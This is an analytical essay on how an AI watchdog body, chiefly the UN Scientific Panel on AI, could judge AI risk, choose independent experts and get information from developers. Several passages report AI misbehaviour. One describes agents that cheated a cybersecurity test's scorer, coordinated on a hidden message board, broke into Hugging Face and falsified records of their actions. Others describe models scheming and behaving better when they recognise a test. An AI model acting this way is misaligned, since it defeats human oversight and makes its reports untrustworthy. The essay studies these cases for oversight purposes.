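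Actual incidents are fairly easy to rank by severity. An agent that deletes a file it should have kept has done less harm than one that breaks into another company, and reversible damage is less serious than permanent damage. But nobody has observed whether or how incidents of this size lead to a permanent loss of human control. Jackson and colleagues note that the absence of historical analogues makes it especially hard to map the possible scenarios. A watchdog body that placed "agent leaves its test environment" and "AI takes over" on one scale would be guessing how far apart they are.

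On this account, isolating agents should reduce the danger even if nobody understands their goals, because it removes one of Bengio's three conditions. Changing those goals through training is more doubtful, given the evidence on concealment. The UN Panel concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist. A watchdog body has enough theory to investigate incidents and criticise poor containment, but not enough to say how close humanity is to disaster.

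### What the objection rules out

Without an adequate theory of AI risk, a watchdog body cannot give a single authoritative probability of AI catastrophe. Its members can publish their own estimates with their reasons, but the body should not present an average of these as a scientific finding. Averaging would hide how much the experts disagree without giving anyone a better reason to believe the result.

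It also rules out declaring a general-purpose system safe overall, because nobody can list every way such a system might cause harm. And it rules out using the number of cheats that developers catch to measure the overall danger, at least until investigators have an independent way to find the ones that developers miss.

A watchdog body could still make many useful judgements without an adequate theory. It could report that a particular model lets novices complete more steps of a particular attack, that a developer's containment failed for reasons specialists already understood, or that one defence would block most of the routes analysts have found. It could forecast milestones and publish its record of hits and misses. It could also examine whether a proposed policy would do some good whichever experts turn out to be right, including the pessimists, which is the amendment Narayanan and Kapoor's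 reader wanted.

The UN Panel could start working this way now, before its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027. For each important finding, the members could state what evidence would make them revise it. They might say, for example, which laboratory trial results would lead them to take biological misuse off their list of unresolved questions, and which way each result would settle it. Critics who think the Panel has no theory would then have something specific to check.

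## Choosing the experts and protecting their independence

A watchdog body that lacks a settled theory has to rely on its members' judgement, so readers will want to know who the members are and who pays them. Many of the people who know the newest AI systems best work for the companies that build them or depend on funding from those companies' backers. Excluding all of them would deprive the body of a lot of expertise, but admitting them freely would give critics an easy reason to ignore its results.

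### Expertise and where to find it

Fully assessing the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, for example, takes several kinds of expert. Machine-learning researchers can explain how training might have produced agents that cheat. Security specialists can trace the agents' route and tell whether ordinary precautions would have blocked it. Risk analysts can work out how much one incident should change estimates of the danger. Social scientists can study the company, for instance whether a deadline led staff to skip a check, and lawyers can say who is liable. Biologists would add little here, but a body that covers misuse needs them to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

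The UN Panel leans towards the technical end of this range. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute found a clear bias towards computer science and engineering in its membership. It also counted two physicists and one member each from law, medicine, psychology, philosophy, environmental science and English. The panel has only one lawyer, even though its first brief discussed who should pay when AI agents do damage.

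Conflicts of interest are worse in machine learning than in law or virology, where a professor can usually do good work without any help from OpenAI. Most new AI PhDs go into industry, and those who stay in universities seldom see how a developer trained its latest model or what its internal tests found. Many also rely on companies for grants or computing power. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that industry funding skews AI research heavily towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. Former employees have inside knowledge, but it soon goes out of date, and some still own shares in the company they left.

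The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which a separate industry council, with members from large developers and smaller firms, would tell the experts about new risks and trends without sitting among them. Each working group could also include up to three experts with industry ties, so outsiders would keep a majority in any group of seven or more. It would make sense to reserve those three places for machine learning and security, where inside knowledge is hardest to replace.

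### Selecting members and recording dissent

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the IPCC and the UN Panel have quite different rules for choosing experts and for showing readers where those experts disagree.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | What they look for | How readers learn of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin's Science and Security Board | The Bulletin itself | Knowledge of nuclear weapons, climate, biology or new technologies | One joint statement, with no published vote |
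| IPCC author teams | Governments and other organisations nominate, and an elected bureau of scientists selects | Expertise, with a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines | Standard terms for uncertainty, rival interpretations, published review comments |
| UN Panel | The Secretary-General proposes after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints | Expertise, with a balance of regions and sexes | A clause describing a "broad consensus" |

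The Bulletin can fill a vacancy on its board, which sets the Doomsday Clock, without asking any government. This keeps ministers out of the selection, but a sceptic can say that the Bulletin picks people who already share its outlook. Readers learn the Clock's setting and the reasons for it, but not whether any member wanted a different setting.

IPCC authors seek agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting, as Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. If they cannot agree, they can describe rival interpretations or use a standard vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Bommasani cites critics who found that IPCC authors concentrate on expected outcomes, because they can agree on those, and may leave out or play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel that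 published only what all its members accepted might have least to report about the dangers that many readers most want it to assess.

The UN Panel had to invent its procedures while writing its report. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, according to Oweke, so they passed a vague resolution and left the rules to the Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules. The Panel first met in March 2026 and finished its *Preliminary Report* about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

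In that report's disclaimer, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Panel played down disagreement that it has a mandate to document, and asks what threshold counts as consensus. Ireland's short note of dissent in Bengio's 2024 interim report was more useful than this disclaimer because it showed readers who objected and to what.

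If the Panel announced that 31 of its 40 members accepted a finding about loss of control, and the other nine gave their reasons in a paragraph, a minister could see within a minute how far the members agreed. Naming the nine would let readers check whether they share an employer, but a member may face trouble at home for contradicting a government or a company. The Panel could publish the count and the reasons, and let each dissenter decide whether to be named.

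### Pressure from industry and donors

By Oweke's count, four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The Slovak news agency SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú inteligenciu* (2026) named two of them: Joëlle Barral, who heads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian aid and health. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said all members would serve independently of any government, company or institution. Each has also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise rules out taking orders from an employer, but members who want to keep their jobs may favour their employer's interests without being told to.

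It is hard to tell from members' public remarks whether their jobs affect their views. On 21 September 2026 a reporter asked Barral about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". She answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. The Panel's co-chairs made similar remarks at the same event, so her answer need not have been an executive's defence of her industry. Maria Ressa, a journalist, complained about talk of killer robots, and Yoshua Bengio, who worries about loss of control more than most people, advised against "shouting very loudly".

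Donors are a separate concern. In the July report, the United Nations thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund for money and help in kind. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the report gave no amounts or conditions, and that the Panel had not published its members' declarations of interests. They said this was not evidence of capture, but found it awkward that a body warning about concentrated AI wealth depends on three rich governments and a fund with roots in the technology industry.

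The dispute sharpened on 25 September, four days after the Panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's judgement, but it does not prove that the judgement was bad. The ties that Ahmed reported run through the companies' funders, so their importance depends partly on whether a funder has a financial stake in the watchdog's verdict. A shareholder in a developer does, while a donor who once gave it a grant does not. It also matters whether the money pays a member's salary or a small part of the Panel's travel costs.

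The brief is some evidence against the simplest suspicion, that donors bought leniency. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default explanation of the incident, and called the effects of current training methods a graver concern. Both points were probably unwelcome to OpenAI. But funders may find it easier to influence a panel's choice of subjects than its verdicts, so a panel could be severe on every company and still neglect subjects that don't interest its donors. Tucker and colleagues had complained in July that frontier AI and catastrophic risk received more attention than existing harms, that this matched the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members, and that nobody had explained the ranking.

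If the Panel published its members' interests and counted their votes, outsiders could test these suspicions by checking whether members with ties to developers or their funders voted differently from the rest.

### Pressure from government

The clearest recent example of government pressure is in the United States, where the Commerce Department has a small centre that tests AI models, which it recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that the centre had no permanent head. In April one director lost the job within days of getting it. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since then. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular AI systems,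 and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Anyone can check who runs the centre and what it has published. The claim about the informal reporting line rests on the two anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The Associated Press described critics' fears that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but gave no example of this happening. However, outsiders have no way to notice such a change while the centre publishes nothing.

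Some people think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. OpenAI, whose models such a centre would test, has also asked policymakers to fund the centre better.

The department has its own interests in what the centre finds. In June 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues, a Commerce Department export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, and the government reversed the decision 18 days later at its own discretion. Any conclusion by the department's own testers about those models would have embarrassed either the people who imposed the order or those who lifted it.

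Founders who choose a government institute for the access it can get to developers should try to write two protections into law, because a new administration need not keep its predecessor's promises. The law should require the institute to publish results by a fixed date and limit the grounds for dismissing its director to a short list.

The UN Panel is more independent of any one government, although states argued over how independent it should be when they negotiated its creation. Developing countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding the Panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments also tried to protect the Panel from the UN's own offices, which compete for mandates and donors. Oweke reports that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, yet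 that office now coordinates it. The staff who help draft the Panel's reports answer to the Panel on their content and to the United Nations University only for administration, which is a useful safeguard.

### Shared beliefs within the field

Experts can be independent of every company and government and still think alike. This is a particular risk in AI safety because the field grew out of worries about extinction and has ties to effective altruism. Researchers in such a field often read the same forums, apply to the same few foundations for funding and recommend one another for positions.

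Some of the field's main funders have also backed developers. Open Philanthropy, for years one of the largest donors to AI safety research, granted $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then still a non-profit. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and major donor to safety organisations, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A researcher who depends on such a donor's grants for income may hesitate to conclude that financing a safety-minded developer was a mistake, though neither payment is evidence about the UN Panel.

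Recruitment can affect a watchdog's conclusions. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the extinction risk was about eight times the forecasters'. This doesn't show which group was right, but a watchdog recruited only from the AI experts would have announced a very different consensus from one recruited only from the forecasters, and each might have believed that its members were independent.

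Disclosure forms are a poor tool for this problem because they cover financial interests, and money and belief are sometimes hard to separate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Public concern about misaligned agents probably helps LawZero raise funds, but Bengio founded it because he was already concerned.

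The body would be more effective if it recruited people who have disagreed with each other in print and asked each of them at the start what evidence would change their mind. Sceptics and pessimists alike should earn their seats by publishing arguments that other experts have had to answer, and the body need not represent every opinion.

### What the IPCC changed after 2010

The IPCC adopted several remedies for these problems only after a public embarrassment. In one volume of its 2007 assessment, authors wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, far sooner than so much ice could melt. They had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers questioned the passage before publication, but the authors left it in. The error became news in January 2010, when the panel was already under attack over emails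 stolen from British climate researchers. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures.

The review committee, under the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that August. It thought the assessment process had worked well overall, but found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy, even for its leaders. Pachauri had faced accusations over his outside work for companies, though an audit found that he had not profited personally. The committee recommended a strict conflict-of-interest policy, limiting the chair to one assessment cycle, and creating an executive committee with three independent members. It also wanted authors to document their consideration of rival views, and editors to make sure that authors answered serious objections. This last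 recommendation most directly addressed the glacier error, since reviewers had raised objections and nobody had made the authors respond.

The panel was more willing to accept new rules than to share control. In 2011 it adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors and term limits for its leaders. It also created the executive committee, but filled it with its own office-holders instead of outsiders. Pachauri stayed on as chair until 2015.

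An AI body could adopt all of these remedies from the start, but some would need adapting. Tucker and colleagues compare three models of disclosure. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. They prefer the European Medicines Agency's model for the UN Panel because AI companies have so much power. Their own article discloses that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so readers can judge whether that makes her criticism more or less persuasive.

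Recusal means that members step aside from decisions that touch their own interests. An employee of Google DeepMind should not judge a Google model. Google also competes with OpenAI, so the employee's company could gain from a harsh verdict on OpenAI, or lose from it if governments responded with stricter rules for everyone. The safest rule would keep company employees out of every judgement about a particular developer and let them work on general questions, such as how to design an evaluation.

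Funding from several donors protects a body if no single donor can close it by leaving. The United States, the IPCC's largest contributor, stopped paying in 2017, and France and other European countries gave more to fill the gap. Tucker and colleagues want donors to the UN Panel to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular report.

Fixed terms limit how long a company or government can benefit from an ally on an expert body. But the Assembly appointed all 40 members of the UN Panel together, so their three-year terms will also end together. Unless the Assembly reappoints some of them, the Panel will lose most of its experience at once. Staggered terms would avoid this.

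The IPCC was 22 years old when the InterAcademy Council examined it. An AI body should seek such a review sooner, without waiting for a scandal. If the General Assembly reconsiders the UN Panel's terms of reference, diplomats would be better prepared if a group of science academies had already reviewed the Panel's work.

### Could a scientific society speak for the field?

Bommasani thinks the job of forming a scientific consensus on AI policy should go to NeurIPS, the leading conference for AI research. More than 16,000 people attended it in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. He distinguishes three tasks: producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus among scientists about what it means. He considers Bengio's international report the best available synthesis, but argues that no established body does the third task. (He wrote before the UN Panel existed.)

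He proposes some cheap experiments. NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, invite papers that survey scientists' opinions or analyse conflicting evidence, and hold debates on disputed questions, surveying opinion before and after. The topics would be technical ones that policymakers already depend on. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to carry out "state of the art" evaluations, but scientists have not agreed which evaluations qualify. Another topic is the use of computing power to decide which models a law should cover. A US executive order under President Biden required reports on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside different measures.

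Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is outside the conference's scope. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy, and that peer review has always helped to form scientific consensus. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC, and that people with opposed views of the future can still agree on better measurements.

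Dependence on industry is a more serious problem. Bommasani acknowledges that companies provide much of NeurIPS's funding and many of its attendees, and that the make-up of its leadership raises the same concern. He thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. The comparison is weak because an editor can replace a reviewer who has a conflict, but a conference that needs its sponsors cannot easily replace them all. NeurIPS also attracts few of the biologists, lawyers and risk analysts that a watchdog needs, so it would be a poor place to judge a developer's conduct or the danger of an epidemic.

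Its surveys could still be valuable to a separate watchdog body. Specialists in language processing ran a similar one in 2022 that asked about industry influence and fears of advanced AI. Suppose 31 of the UN Panel's 40 members accepted a finding but only 40 per cent of several thousand surveyed researchers did. The Panel would have to explain whether it knew more than the researchers or the UN had chosen its members badly. If the survey also asked respondents where they worked, readers could compare opinion in the companies with opinion in the universities.

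## Getting information that developers hold

A watchdog body's experts, however carefully chosen, can judge only the evidence they can see, and frontier developers control most of it. Governments also keep their nuclear weapons secret, but outsiders have been counting those weapons for decades.

### What outsiders can count

The Bulletin began publishing the Nuclear Notebook in 1987. Its compilers at the Federation of American Scientists start with what governments disclose in treaty declarations, budgets and testimony. They then look for missile silos, submarines and bombers on commercial satellite photographs, and work out how many warheads these could carry. Their estimates can be very accurate. When the American government announced in 2010 that its stockpile had held 5,113 warheads the previous autumn, the Federation's estimate was 5,100. But photographs don't show whether a closed silo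 has a missile in it, which limited what the Federation's researchers could learn from them about a new field of silos they found in western China in 2021.

Data centres are the closest thing in AI to missile silos, because outsiders can detect them. Chip makers report their sales, and large data centres need building permits, power lines and cooling equipment that is visible from space. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this kind of evidence to estimate the computing power of the largest sites. A watchdog could use such estimates to work out roughly how large a model a company is able to train. It could not tell whether the company is training a new model or answering customers' questions, because a data centre looks much the same from above in either case.

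Published test scores are easy to collect, but developers choose which scores to publish, and they usually publish none for models they have not announced. Incidents are the hardest to count, because an outsider learns of one only if the company, a victim or an employee reveals it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the agents' break-in at Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that figure yet, but if it is roughly right, a tally based on news reports would probably have missed many of the incidents.

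A Notebook for AI would therefore be good at counting what companies have built, but it would miss much of what has gone wrong. To learn more, a watchdog needs developers to give it access, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time, which weakens their results.

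### Public documents

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing the tests they ran and the results. A watchdog can compare cards across companies and years, and notice when a company stops reporting a test. But it can't tell from the cards what else a company left out. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in late 2025, the card mentioned no pre-release safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run such tests without reporting them, and that outsiders had no way to know.

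A watchdog can also send companies questions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named several outside organisations that had tested its o3 model, including the American and British government institutes, Apollo Research, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit. Another answer in the survey said that outside organisations had taken part but did not name them. Even a refusal is useful, because the watchdog can publish it and ask again the next year.

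### Tests through a public interface

Anyone can pay to test a released model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a program send the model questions and collect the answers. A watchdog can use the API to repeat a company's published tests or run new ones without special permission. But it can't learn anything this way about unreleased models or how the company trained the released one.

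The developer can also read the questions and could train its next model on them, which would make the test worthless. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot meant to prevent this. Outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, while Google kept the model's inner workings secret from them. Google still controlled part of the system that was supposed to enforce this secrecy, so the evaluators had to trust Google to some extent.

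The evaluators came from AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to press for outside audits of frontier developers, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with more than 30 co-authors, sets out how such audits could work. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of evaluation and would gain influence if companies took the advice.

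### Testing before release

Some developers let outsiders examine a model before customers can use it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes. Early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, helped the American testers learn how it worked, and they then found two security flaws. They first thought the flaws were useless to attackers but changed their minds after further analysis, which testers with only a few days might not have done.

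This kind of testing also comes late, because a model may behave badly during training or internal use months before any outsider sees it. The public may not learn what the testers looked for, either. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before wider release, which supports an executive order of June 2026, but it had not published the framework by September. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from both left and right had asked for its release. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the organisations object to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Until the framework is public, a watchdog told that a model has passed the review cannot tell what the review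 required.

### Internal records

With access to internal records, evaluators can study models that a company uses but does not sell. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. METR used this access to assess the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies, which nobody could have done from system cards.

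METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows in more detail what such access involves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are on METR's staff, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The three took no payment from OpenAI. An agreement of 29 July limited them to seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had and whether they concealed their actions. It covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards.

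The designers of the cybersecurity test estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets could not be broken into in the permitted way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded from the agents' written reasoning that most were looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

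The investigators reached these findings only because they went back. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of intrusion. After early drafts showed the limits of that selection, OpenAI invited the investigators to return twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They also received about 1.2 million entries from the board itself, many of them fragments of files, and talked at length with nine OpenAI researchers. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board.

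There was a good deal they could not check:

- They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either.
- They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate.
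- It also excluded the message boards that OpenAI says agents had used in training since May, and what they did to the company's own systems after 13 July.

The records were not fully reliable, since in about 7 per cent of the transcripts an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. The forgeries the investigators found were small and obvious trials, but better ones would have been harder to find. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits to have AI agents read it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the agents making errors and could not rule out that the agents had lied. A watchdog should use a model from a different developer for this work, if the company will give that model access to its data.

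OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but the investigators could state at the top of their report whether the redactions mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. One of the exceptions concerned how the company had trained and used the main model, so readers know that important information is missing there, though not what it is.

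According to The Decoder, METR has also said that a full investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Without access to the main model or the training data, the August team could establish very little about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would attack another company.

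### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor, who has continuing access inside a company, might notice warning signs before an incident, while an investigator who arrives afterward has to reconstruct what happened. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such assessors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. That month the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, published a letter calling for embedded assessors at every frontier developer. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that more than 100 experts had signed the letter. They wanted assessors to review incidents, safeguards and how companies train and oversee their models. One signatory, David Duvenaud, a former team lead at Anthropic, said assessors would also need protection from retaliation.

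Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which reviews the biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval.

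*Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's employee-level access to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But unlike a bank, which cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table gives the terms reported in Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

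| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | How good and how complete OpenAI's alignment evaluations are | Six weeks at first, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
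| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo published its terms in the most detail. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

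Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees message one another. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes her telling NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". The limits on messages and interviews make each other worse. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a manager overruled a safety warning. Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof, and the proof may well be in the messages it cannot read.

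OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and request official statements about things they have heard informally. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it does not explain why the company promised "employee-like access" two months earlier. As Zvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is one of the main things an embedded assessor could do.

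Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the programme. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi, the stated reason for the firings involved sharing information with outside collaborators on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may discourage other employees from telling an assessor about a problem.

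### Legal powers of inspection

All the access described so far depends on the developer's consent. Lawmakers have begun to require disclosure, but mostly to officials rather than the public.

| Law | What developers must disclose | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, on request, and serious incidents, to the Commission's AI Office | Very little as of right |
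| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A safety framework and a report on each new model, to everyone; critical incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | The framework and model reports with redactions, and from 2027 a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | A safety framework, to everyone; incidents, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The framework with redactions, and the office's annual reports |

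Of the three, only the EU's law comes close to allowing inspection. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so with access to its source code. It can fine a company that refuses. It is less clear how deep the access should go in ordinary cases. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means in practice.

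The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which is close to a watchdog with legal powers behind it. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model and can ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs. But its members have a duty of confidentiality, so they may know about a danger they cannot describe in public. An outside watchdog would have to rely on whatever the Commission chose to release.

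California's law makes more information public, but developers can redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but a watchdog has no right to read it. The attorney general can seek internal documents in a lawsuit, and some could become public at trial, perhaps years after the events.

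### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Regulators will hear within days about events that qualify as incidents. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would have had to report it under that law only if another part of the definition applied. The most likely part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that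 exclusion applies, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking but not the forgery of records. A watchdog that relied on California's yearly summary might therefore never learn of a similar incident at another company.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely on companies choosing to disclose their models' dangerous behaviour. It adds that insurers could cover AI risks more easily if someone independent had checked them. For incident reports, an AI regulator could copy a scheme from aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the reports. Publishing AI incidents in the same way would let any watchdog study them.

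Employees are the remaining source. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped clauses that required departing staff to stay silent and let the company take back their stock options if they talked, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. California's law now forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it covers only staff whose job is to deal with such risks, and only protects reports to officials or within the company. Illinois's Whistleblower Act is broader. It is not specific to AI and protects employees who tell the government about a substantial danger to public safety. Neither law protects someone who takes a document straight to a private watchdog. EU law allows people to go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

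The podcaster Wiblin sees signs that large majorities of both parties in Congress could support mandatory incident reporting and protection for AI whistleblowers, possibly with enough votes to override a presidential veto. Congressional committees can make company staff answer questions under oath without any new law. Wiblin suggests they ask whether a company has ever run a safety test whose results were too embarrassing to publish.

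### Models that recognise a test

Even an evaluator with complete access to a model may get a false result if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini after the company trained them to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. But OpenAI warned that models were also getting better at recognising evaluations, which might explain part of the drop.

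A model misbehaved more when researchers removed its awareness that it was in a test, and less when they added such awareness, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIがAIモデルの隠れたずるさを減らす実証、o3とo4-miniで実現* (2025). This effect could make a watchdog's measurements unreliable. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks that it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 0.5 per cent of them. They would get the same figure from a model that never recognised a test and whose true rate of misbehaviour had fallen from 10 to 0.5 per cent.

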